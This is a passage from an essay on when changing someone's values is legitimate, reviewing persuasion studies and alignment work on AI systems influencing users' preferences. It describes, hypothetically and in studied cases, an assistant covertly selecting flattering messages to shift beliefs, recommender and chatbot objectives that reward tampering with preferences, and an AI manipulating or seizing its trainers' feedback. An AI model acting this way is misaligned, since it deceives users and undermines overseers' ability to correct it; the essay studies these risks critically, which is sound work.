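Sudden changes cause the opposite problem. Someone might choose to look at a photograph of a slaughterhouse and never want meat again. She has no chance to slow the change down, but it's hard to see how anyone has wronged her. A reader of Ammann's proposal compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous. A person could sensibly want to cross, both by her present standards and by those she would have if she knew more. Ammann admits that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes. It would ordinarily forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world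 peaceful. She still thinks giving up the criterion would risk much worse outcomes.

Cara's hypnosis is a bridge of this kind, since she can't redirect it once she is in a trance. But she could cancel beforehand, and she could agree with the hypnotist on exactly which taste he would remove. If control in advance counts, she passes.

### Swapping the outcome

None of this deals with people who excuse a process because they like where it led. Suppose again that Ben learns what the assistant did and is grateful. Someone could ask him whether he would be just as grateful if it had used the same flattery and secret selection to make him keener on eating meat. If the idea outrages him, he is grateful mostly that he became a vegetarian, rather than for the way it happened.

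Researchers can ask the same question in a survey. In an invented example, they describe an assistant that secretly picks its messages to change people's opinions about meat. They tell a randomly chosen half of the respondents that the assistant led people to the respondent's own view, and the other half that it led people to the opposite view. In the first half, 78 per cent approve of the process, compared with 41 per cent in the second. Because the descriptions differ only in the outcome, the 37-point gap shows how much approval of the process depends on approval of the result.

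The figures also limit how many people endorse the process whatever its outcome. These people would approve of both versions, so they make up at most 41 per cent, the share who approve when they dislike the result. Because 78 and 41 add up to 119, at least 19 per cent must approve of both. The true figure is probably near 41, since few people would approve only when the assistant led others to a view they themselves reject. A researcher who reported only the 78 per cent would make the assistant look about twice as acceptable as it is.

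The gap means little without the levels of approval. Suppose the researchers ask about two more processes:

| Process | Approve if it led to their own view | Approve if it led to the opposite view | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 86% | 74% | 12 |
| Secretly chosen messages | 78% | 41% | 37 |
| Brainwashing | 5% | 3% | 2 |

Brainwashing has the smallest gap between the two approval figures because hardly anyone approves of it in either case. The lower figure is a better guide, and by that measure open discussion scores much higher.

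Real surveys have found the same kind of bias. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, studied opinions about nudges, such as making one option the default. American adults and practising policymakers both judged nudges in general to be more ethical when the examples suited their politics than when the examples went against them. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the partisan cues. This suggests that a test could leave out the outcome instead of swapping it. But people who aren't told the outcome may imagine one they like, while a swap makes them consider one they dislike.

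Users' opinions of a chatbot can also shift with the outcome, though less predictably. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and its manner as more collaborative, when it argued for the conspiracy theory. The researchers suggest that this was because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued against one was challenging their judgement. But when the researchers pooled all four studies and counted only conversations in which the chatbot did as instructed, participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that argued against the theories. A survey can stipulate that only the outcome differs, but in an experiment, changing the outcome can also change the process. In the first study, about 27 per cent of the chatbot's checkable claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with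 12 per cent when it argued against one.

Some of the gap may be reasonable. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is wrong, and hears about a method of discussion that she thinks is equally likely to be good or useless. A good method leads people to the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and a useless one does so 50 per cent of the time. If she learns that the method led someone to her own view, she should be about 60 per cent confident that it is good, compared with about 34 per cent if it led to the opposite view. She isn't being biased, because a method that gives what looks like a wrong answer probably is worse. This defence assumes that there is a right answer about meat, and it applies less to secretly chosen messages, since people can object to those however reliable they are.

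*The Fake News Effect* (2020), an experiment on political news, separates bias from this sort of reasoning. About 1,000 Americans answered questions with numerical answers by giving their median estimate, the number they thought the truth was as likely to be above as below. News that the truth is higher should then be as believable to them as news that it is lower. But on political topics, people trusted the news more when it favoured their party. An outcome swap could use the same method. Ana could rate the wrongness of eating meat on a nine-point scale, choosing the number that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. If she then trusts a process more for moving people above that number than for moving them below it, her existing opinion doesn't explain the difference.

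Asking about the swap may also improve people's answers. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs, and that prompting them to consider those possibilities should reduce the biases. Ben might therefore want to change his first answer after hearing the second question. That helps if he is making up his own mind, but a survey with both questions will have to vary their order.

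The test works badly when someone chooses a process for its result. Cara wouldn't approve of hypnosis that made her crave cigarettes more, but her disapproval isn't evidence about whether her treatment was legitimate. In such cases, the swap has to change both what the person wanted and what she got. We could ask Cara whether a hypnotist may give someone a taste for olives if they want one. If she says yes, she approves of the method when it serves its client, whichever way the client's tastes change.

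A process can still pass the test by changing someone's opinion of the method itself. After the covert messaging, Dora rated covert messaging 90 out of 100. If she admires it as a technique, she may approve of it even when it spreads views she rejects.

### Judgement by others

The remaining test is to ask people who haven't been through the change whether it made someone wiser. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) based a method on this question for finding out which values should guide chatbots. They used GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer difficult questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. From each interview, GPT-4 wrote a card listing what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. Participants then read short stories about invented people who had moved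 from the value on one card to the value on another, and said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

One value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. In one story, the narrator has always relied on discipline to achieve things and feels worn out. After a chat with a friend about astronomy leads to hours of happy research, the narrator concludes that curiosity works better. Participants saw this as a gain in wisdom because both values serve the same purpose, but they saw no such gain between curiosity and a healthy family life, which are good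 for different things.

People agreed more than one might expect. The arrows contained only one small cycle, and 89 per cent of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. Outside judges also have the advantage that the process hasn't changed them, so it can't produce their approval unless it influences them too.

But GPT-4 wrote the stories, following steps designed to make each transition look like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that nobody yet knows how much. To help find out, GPT-4 could swap the outcome of the astronomy story and write about someone who drifts between enthusiasms until discipline lets her finish something. If readers think she became wiser in this version too, they are probably responding to the storytelling.

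A larger problem is that these stories mainly describe what changed rather than how it changed. Ben's and Ana's stories could both describe someone who had always valued kindness and came to see that it should extend to animals. Unless the story also mentions the secret assistant, readers can judge only the result, not the process. Reading the conversations wouldn't be enough either. For example, the rules in *Who's in Charge?* for identifying distorted values require that the AI's influence within the conversation caused the distortion. Someone applying them to Ben's chats would see facts and compliments, but not how the assistant had chosen them.

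The verdict also depends on who is judging. Most people eat meat, so a majority might decide that Ana had become sentimental. People have often thought the same of reformers whom later generations admired. The moral graph offers some protection against this, because it ranks values by following chains of arrows instead of counting votes. In the abortion scenario, women who had considered an abortion mentioned one value most often. As more people took part, that value rose in this ranking but slipped slightly in a direct count. This is encouraging, though it is one value in one study.

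Some of the same researchers later tried to say more about what makes a change an improvement. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They suggest, among other things, requiring that a new value improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission in the old one. When two values conflict, a broader one might improve on both. For example, respect for the people one is talking to can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. They describe work of this kind as still mostly theoretical.

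This makes "wiser" depend less on a vote, but it still leaves out the process by which values change. If Ben already cared about suffering but had overlooked animals, the assistant corrected an omission in his values by secretly manipulating him.

### The tests applied

The table assumes that Ana would have accepted staying a meat-eater, and that Ben would object to anyone steering him secretly in either direction.

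| Test | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Passes: the group hid nothing | Fails: he would object on learning how the assistant worked | Passes: she knew what the hypnotist would do |
| Content independence | Passes: the arguments decided the outcome | Fails: its makers could have chosen another outcome | Fails: hypnosis could have removed other tastes |
| Course correction | Passes: she could argue or leave | Fails: he couldn't redirect a change he didn't know about | Passes only if control beforehand counts |
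| Outcome swap | Passes | Fails | Passes only if the swap also changes what she wanted |
| Judgement by others | Depends on who judges | Same as Ana, unless the judges hear about the assistant | Probably passes: most people think quitting is wise |

Every test distinguishes Ana from Ben except the judgement of others, which does so only if the judges know how each of them changed. Cara does worst on the tests that don't involve asking her opinion. A process that can instil any preference, or that can't be stopped halfway, deserves a close look, but neither feature shows that the person undergoing it objects. If she can still judge the process by her own values, it therefore makes sense to treat these features as warnings and let her informed answer decide whether the process is endorsed.

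Beth is a harder case. Disclosure after the fact doesn't help, because she has read the psychologists' invoices and still thanks the dean, and her colleagues may well think she has become wiser. The outcome swap works better, because she will probably be horrified if someone asks her whether the dean could just as rightly have had her brainwashed into idleness. But the psychologists could have prevented that reaction by teaching her to admire brainwashing for its own sake. The strongest evidence against them would then be that they could have given her almost any values they liked and that she had no way to stop them, neither of which depends on what she now endorses.

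## How well do people judge what changed their minds?

Beth knows what changed her because she has read the psychologists' invoices, but most people have to work it out for themselves. Any test that relies on their opinion assumes that they can recognise what influenced them, or at least accept a true account of it, and that they can judge that influence separately from its result. Experiments give reason to doubt both assumptions.

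### Recognising an influence

Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, began by telephoning 810 Californians to ask why they saved energy. Of four reasons, people rated protecting the environment as the most important and others doing it as the least. Yet how often they said they tried to save energy barely correlated with how much they thought it helped the environment (0.06), and correlated much more strongly with how often they thought other people tried (0.45 for their neighbours). This proves little by itself, since people who save energy may just assume that their neighbours do too.

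So the researchers ran a field experiment in a Californian town. They hung leaflets on front doors, promoting habits such as turning off unnecessary lights. One set of leaflets appealed to the environment, one to social responsibility and one to saving money. A fourth reported truthfully that most people in the community already did these things, and a fifth gave no reason. Electricity meters showed that households with the message about their neighbours used about 13.0 kilowatt-hours a day while the leaflets were going out, compared with 14.2 in the other groups combined. But when interviewers asked how much the leaflets had motivated them, these households gave the lowest average rating, 1.76 on a four-point scale.

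The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Only 46 of the 271 households with usable meter readings had received the neighbour message, and the saving was no longer statistically significant a month later. The rating of 1.76 was clearly lower than only one other rating, the 2.07 for the environmental message. The question may also have misled people, because asking what "motivated" them can sound like asking for their reasons, and someone who copies her neighbours may not think of that as a reason.

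But suppose an interviewer asks one of these residents whether she approves of how the leaflet changed her habits. If she thinks it didn't change them, she is judging a process she has misunderstood. The researchers can tell her that the message reduced electricity use on average, but not whether it affected her household. She can use that information to judge the policy of sending out such leaflets, but not her own change of habits.

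The leaflets are also a problem for the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, because people could see the message and still seem not to have noticed its effect on them.

### Defending an answer one never gave

People can be wrong about their earlier opinions too. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people in Sweden to rate twelve political statements on a tablet. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The tablet had secretly moved two of these four answers to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a policy now appeared to oppose it. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the other half also had to explain it. Everyone could change an answer that looked wrong.

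Participants corrected 48 per cent of the altered answers in a first experiment with 140 people and 50 per cent in a second with 232. They were more likely to correct opinions they had held strongly and confidently. In the second experiment, people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning made more corrections, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

A week later, participants rated the same statements again. The table gives the share of answers that were then on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer. The row for all altered answers combines the two rows above it.

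| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people accepted | 41% | 47% |
| Altered answers that people corrected | 10% | 8% |
| All altered answers | 26% | 27% |
| Answers the tablet left alone | 12% | 17% |

The first row overstates the effect, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they were less sure of, and some of those opinions might have changed anyway. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, because the tablet altered a random selection of answers. By that comparison, the trick moved an extra 10 to 14 answers in every hundred to the other side, which is still a large effect for a few minutes with a tablet.

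Explaining an accepted answer made the shift larger. When Strandberg and colleagues pooled both experiments, people who had only confirmed a false answer had moved about 20 points towards it on a 100-point scale shortly afterwards, while those who had also explained it had moved about 30. A week later the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. Many of the philosophers who add conditions to endorsement hope that reflection will protect people. Participants who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of them, so reflection may have helped some notice the trick, though the difference could be chance. But those who missed the trick used their reasoning to defend the false answer shown on the tablet.

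An interviewer who asks Ben to explain why he is grateful for the assistant may therefore make him more grateful. It would be safer to get a brief answer first, then ask what could be said on the other side. If the company keeps the only record of what Ben agreed to beforehand, it could show him a false one, and he might accept and even defend it. People probably remember agreeing to secret steering better than they remember their views on school funding, but someone other than the company should still keep the record.

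Deception may not be necessary for this effect. Researchers funded by Fundação BIAL compared the usual trick with a version without deception and found no large difference in how much people's beliefs changed. They suggest that explaining an opinion can move people towards it even if they know it isn't theirs. They also think the honest version could help people change harmful beliefs about themselves or their lives. Cara might well agree to an exercise like that but could object to the deceptive version, so process endorsement can distinguish the two even if they change her beliefs equally.

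### Judging the method by its result

Someone who knows how they were influenced still has to judge that influence without being swayed by the outcome. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested this with 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies of whether executions deter murder. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Some students read that the first study found a deterrent effect and the second found none, while others read the reverse.

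Students rated the study that supported their own view as better conducted and more convincing, and they found detailed faults in the other study's method. The quality of the methods can't explain this, because the researchers had swapped the results. Some of the difference in ratings may be reasonable, as with the outcome swap. But the students were judging research designs, which have agreed standards that anyone can look up, while Ben would have to judge flattery and secret selection without such standards.

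The students also said that reading both studies had made them surer of their original views. That finding is less secure, because it relies on their own reports of how their opinions had changed.

Ratings of chatbots raise a similar problem. In the user studies reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people talked to an objective assistant, an ordinary one, or one of two sycophantic ones, which flattered or agreed too readily. The objective assistant scored lowest on respect, averaging 3.66 compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. Yet the researchers found no clear difference in how often people changed their opinions, so a lower rating didn't mean that an assistant had interfered more with what people thought.

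*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort what users believed, how they judged right and wrong, or what they did. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might, for example, confirm a delusion, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations. Users often asked for the responses that created the risk of distortion, such as a verdict on a partner or the exact words of a message to send.

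The researchers then looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a conversation had actually distorted the user's value judgements or actions.

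The low ratings in that last group are less reassuring than they look, because the signs often included the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation rate it badly. *Who's in Charge?* also reports no case of actually distorted value judgements among the 1.5 million conversations, but the method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm before the conversation ended. It might find Ben on the day he discovers what the assistant did, but it would never find someone like Beth, who is glad of the change.

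These ratings don't show that users like being disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to rely on their own judgement. A thumbs up is also closer to result endorsement than to process endorsement, since nobody described the process to users before they gave the rating. So the study isn't evidence against asking people whether they endorse a truthfully described process, but a company can't substitute satisfaction scores for asking.

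### What chatbots persuade with

Ben's assistant tailors each message to him, which is what many people fear from persuasive AI. But tailoring seems to matter much less than the quantity of facts and evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models, covering 707 issues in all. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, on average, to its effect on a 100-point scale. Models told to use plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

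About 81 per cent of the models' claims were broadly accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

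In a more realistic version of Ben's case, the assistant would therefore give him fewer compliments and far more information, most of it true. He would think about it and feel that he was learning. Someone who checked only whether the assistant had engaged his reason would have trouble finding anything wrong.

His impression of having learned something would not be much help either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to a debater's reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted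 persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Ben's answer to "Was the assistant honest with you?" would therefore be very weak evidence of whether it was. A fact-checker could find out, and Ben could then judge the process after reading the fact-checker's report. Someone who approves of "an assistant that gave me a great deal of evidence" may change her mind on learning that a quarter of it was wrong and that she hadn't noticed.

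The same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests waiting before asking people what they think of an influence, because by then it may have less effect on the opinions they use to judge it. But they will also have forgotten much of the conversation, and the Swedish experiments show how easily people can lose track of what they used to think.

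### Telling people about the influence

If people can't recognise an influence on their own, someone can tell them about it. George Loewenstein and colleagues did this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), an experiment with hypothetical advance directives for medical care. The form's default option favoured either comfort or prolonging life. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default still influenced both groups.

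Defenders of nudges can fairly conclude that defaults don't need secrecy to work, but not that people endorsed them. Some people may have been happy to accept a suggestion, while others may have tried to ignore it and failed, or not cared enough about a hypothetical illness to choose again. Their choices look the same in each case, so researchers have to ask people what they think of the default as well as record whether it worked.

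In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups. Everyone talked to the same persuasive chatbot, which was instructed to argue for a policy using facts and to hide its aim. One group received no special notice, and another saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot's messages were AI-generated. The third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

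| What people saw | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no practical difference to how manipulative people thought the conversation was, but the instructions did. People who had seen the instructions rated the conversation about 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who had seen only the label. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. The label probably failed because people already knew they had been talking to an AI (at least 98 per cent did in every group). This matters for the law because since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, but that rule doesn't make them reveal what the chatbot is meant to do.

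The verdict therefore depended on the description, as it does for Ben, and the detail that changed it was the chatbot's instructions.

People who learn that someone is trying to persuade them may dismiss good arguments along with bad ones. So although about half of the chatbot's influence disappeared when people knew about the instructions, that half was not necessarily manipulation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling people that the model was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive, so the warning helped them keep their mistaken beliefs.

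General warnings can also have large effects. In two experiments with 3,208 participants, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), such warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes and beliefs by about 46 per cent. Whether that is good depends on what the AI was saying. If a warning makes people equally suspicious of Ben's assistant and an honest tutor, it hasn't helped them tell the two apart.

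Other warnings change what people think of an AI without protecting them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot. A label warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less and see it as less objective. It didn't reliably change how right they felt, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This may be because people like hearing that they were right, whoever tells them. People can disapprove of an influence and know what is wrong with it, yet still be swayed by it.

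Her disapproval still counts, and the criterion may be most useful where people can't resist an influence they object to.

### What would informed endorsement look like?

None of these experiments directly measured the endorsement that the criterion requires. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest, but everyone in their experiment judged the campaign after talking to its chatbot. By then the chatbot had changed their opinions, and it may also have changed their view of such chatbots. A further experiment could measure how much of people's approval was produced by the process itself.

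In a hypothetical experiment, one group reads the chatbot's instructions and judges whether the method is acceptable without talking to the chatbot. A second group has the conversation first and then reads the instructions. Suppose that 30 per cent of the first group and 48 per cent of the second find the method acceptable. The conversation has then raised approval by 18 points. Some people in the second group may have found the method less unpleasant than it sounds, which is a good reason to approve of it more. To account for this, a third group could read the instructions and several transcripts of other people's conversations, on issues the group cares little about. If 44 per cent of them accept the method, 14 of the 18 points probably come from knowing what the conversations are like and only 4 from having been persuaded.

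The 44 per cent looks like the best estimate of informed endorsement, since the third group knows what happens in the conversations and the chatbot hasn't tried to persuade them. But reading a transcript is not the same as being in the conversation, so some of the last 4 points may also come from experience. The third group might change its answer if it learned how many of the chatbot's claims were false, or saw conversations with people who were lonely or ill. Researchers can measure how much each piece of information changes people's answers, but they still have to decide which pieces people need before their answers count as informed.

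## Could an AI system be held to this criterion?

In an experiment, researchers decide what to tell participants about an influence before the participants judge it. An AI system that influences people could write its own description of that influence, choose when to show it, and predict how each person will react. Several researchers have proposed ways to make such systems respect people's views about how their values change. Most of these proposals fail because the system can affect the approval it needs.

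### Asking before a change

Ashton and Franklin think an ideal recommender system would respect its users' preferences about how their preferences change. Before showing a recommendation, it would predict how the recommendation was likely to change the user and ask whether the user was comfortable with that. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, though not about its effects.

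The case of Finley, who became obsessed with jazz videos within a few weeks, shows how hard it is to ask the right question. Finley could sensibly agree to each of several hundred videos without agreeing to the obsession, so the company would have to ask about the whole series. It could say, for instance, that people who start watching these videos often end up watching for hours a day. But it can only do that if it can forecast how the series will affect the viewer.

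Ashton and Franklin also suggest that, without needing a forecast, the system could show users the preferences it has inferred, with examples of what they have watched, and let them reject those preferences. Someone classed as a fan of 1970s musicals could say that the few evenings they spent watching them weren't typical. But Ashton and Franklin don't want to stop recommenders from changing people altogether. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and they think a system that kept people from acquiring tastes they wanted would also be bad.

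They concede that none of this would end manipulation, because a recommender could first change someone's meta-preferences and then change the person's tastes in ways the new meta-preferences allow. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to shift. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for dinner without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. They say further research is needed on how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. Short chats have shifted people's moral judgements for weeks, so it would be unwise to rely on meta-preferences being hard to change.

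The earlier remedy of asking about the whole sequence at the start may not work here, because a system that learns by trial and error may have no plan for anyone to disclose.

### Whose preferences should count?

Rewarding an AI system for satisfying people's preferences may be enough to make it tamper with those preferences, even if nobody instructs it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why by making a small change to a standard model of decision-making. In that model, a system takes actions, each action changes the world, and a fixed reward function scores every step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

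Carroll and colleagues let the scoring change too. Let w be the state of the world, a the system's action, and θ the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate things. The world and the person then change together, with probabilities

T(wₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | wₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(wₜ, aₜ, wₜ₊₁). The same step can therefore get a high score from a person's later self and a low one from their earlier self.

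In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, Bob scores the first exposure at −100. Once converted, he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system counts each score as Bob gives it, converting him pays off in any interaction of three steps or more. No policy is best by the standards of both Bobs, so someone has to decide which scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so:

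| Whose preferences score each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Converting Bob pays off after a single step |
| The person's at the start | The system locks in whatever they wanted first |
| Those they would have had without the system | It can't help them improve on that, and may still push them elsewhere |
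| The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | It often has nothing useful left to do |
| The person's at that moment, looking only one step ahead | It may still choose clickbait, and it can do less |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which set that is |
| Every set the person could come to have, each with a veto | It often has to do nothing |

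The row about starting preferences comes closest to before-the-fact endorsement, but it has two faults. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and push him back if he recovers. The system can also drive people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system serving his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he became.

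Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, scoring each moment by the person's preferences at that moment rewards influence over long periods. Suppose the system can change someone's preferences once, irreversibly. If the best long-run average score after the change exceeds the best average without it by some fixed margin, then over a long enough period every optimal policy influences the person. Say the unchanged person can average at most 6 points a day, the changed person can average 7, and making the change loses 300 points. The system makes up the loss after 300 days and gains an extra point each day after that. A shorter horizon would remove this incentive but could introduce others, such as an incentive to show clickbait, which scores well at once and loses users' trust only later.

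Companies already train AI in ways that resemble these objectives. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time are close to the first row. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished replies are closer to the second, which may help explain why they flatter people. Developers often train a separate scoring model to imitate such ratings. *Who's in Charge?* tested one designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes gave higher scores to replies that carried more risk of disempowering the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the gradual result "preference laundering", meaning that a system's own objectives end up as its users' preferences.

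Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is in the last row. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as if the system did nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The rule is more demanding than requiring approval both before and after, because it gives a veto to every version the system could produce, including those it never does. Suppose the system could help Cara stop smoking but could also make her adore cigarettes. The Cara who adores cigarettes would veto the help, even though she will never exist. A more persuasive system could produce more versions of a person, each with a veto. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real settings, and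 Carroll and colleagues admit that it often does so in their examples.

Process endorsement requires evaluating the change from one θ to another, but the model's reward functions also leave this out, scoring only actions and their effects on the world. Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories, but he can't separately object to becoming someone who likes them. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding scores for such changes, which would bring the model close to E(s, p). The two Bobs could still score the same change differently.

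They also show that we can't identify the right answer from the mathematics alone. If the numbers stay the same but the story behind them changes, turning Bob into someone who welcomes the influence can look like helping him. Whether it looks like help depends on facts about the process that aren't in the numbers.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran take up the idea of treating preferences as something a system changes, and add limits that apply whoever approves. One of them, which they call bounded influence, compares a person's preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention. The gap at time t is the distance between the average preferences expected under each:

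Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

The sum of these gaps over time must stay within a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a cap δ_max. The budget is meant to limit how far a system can shift someone, and the cap is meant to limit how fast.

As written, the budget counts how long a shift lasts as well as its size, and the cap limits the size of a shift rather than its speed. Suppose Ben would have kept rating the wrongness of eating meat at 3 out of 9, but his assistant moves him to 5 in the first week and he stays there. The gap is 2 every week, so a year of it uses 104 points of the budget, while a change of mood that lasted a week would use only 2. A cap of 2 would permit the whole shift in that first week but forbid a shift of 3 points spread over ten years. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to how much the gap grows from one week to the next.

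Comparing averages also hides some influence. A system equally likely to move Ben two points up or two points down would leave his expected rating unchanged, so it would appear not to influence him. A regulator applying the formula to a whole population could similarly miss a chatbot like the one Teng and colleagues tested, which pushed strict people towards leniency and lenient people towards strictness.

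Both faults can be fixed. A harder problem is that the limits apply whether or not people want the change. Cara's treatment changes her tastes sharply in an afternoon, so any cap low enough to stop Ben's assistant would probably stop her hypnotist too. Exempting changes that people ask for would solve this, but it would bring back the problem of a system that first shapes what they ask for.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distances, tolerances and baselines for others to settle. They say that the right comparison in education might be a human tutor, and that a no-intervention baseline works badly where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For the hungry wife, staying close to that baseline means staying hungry. Still, there is good reason to have a budget, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the influence and so limits the damage when every test of approval has failed.

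### Endorsement and legitimacy

The AI researcher Abram Demski starts from trust between people. In Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation*, one person endorses another's opinion if she expects that she would adopt it on learning what it was. For a claim X, Ana endorses the farmer's opinion when

P_Ana(X | P_farmer(X) = p) = p.

If X is rain tomorrow, and she supposes that the farmer puts the chance at 80 per cent, her own estimate becomes 80 per cent too. She can endorse him about rain without endorsing him about animals.

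This comes close to approval of a process when a person applies it to her own future opinions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that a rational person should always trust her future opinions in this way. Demski thinks that is unrealistic for human beings, who forget things and get drunk or exhausted. Before the retreat, Dora can predict that her score will be 95 afterwards and still keep her present score at 30, because she expects ten days without sleep to cloud her judgement. She might well let a similar prediction about the seminar change her mind. So Dora can decide beforehand how far to trust her later opinions, without assuming that she already knows best.

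Problems arise when a system tries to maximize endorsement. Dora's trust is an imperfect guide, and a system that searches for whatever she would trust most will tend to find cases where her trust is misplaced. Demski therefore distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, the ideal that endorsement aims at. Dora can be wrong about what is legitimate, just as she can be wrong about what is good.

The distinction between facilitation and manipulation matters for how an AI treats correction. Imagine a system that assumes its trainers' future feedback will always be right. It would have no reason to resist them, and would act on corrections it expected before receiving them. But if it could talk them into approving of something, or seize control of the feedback, it would also count the resulting approval as right. Demski would train it to discount feedback that it had obtained by manipulating people.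 The system would then be applying to itself the rule that a process should be judged without counting the approval of people who have been through it.

To meet this criterion, an AI system would have to recognise manipulation, and Demski offers no short definition. Demski gives a long list of signs of legitimate reasoning, including valid logic, assumptions that many people accept, the absence of an agenda, and a chance for others to object. Demski expects legitimacy to be about as complicated as human values, and hopes that a system with a roughly correct idea of it would work with people to improve that idea. But Demski accepts that ruling out many methods of manipulation while missing a few "can easily be catastrophic". One commenter adds that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, so a system could end up in different places depending on where it started.

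That division of work seems right to me, but it makes people's endorsement only evidence of legitimacy, as the residents' approval was when the town council vetted retreats.

### Searching for a yes

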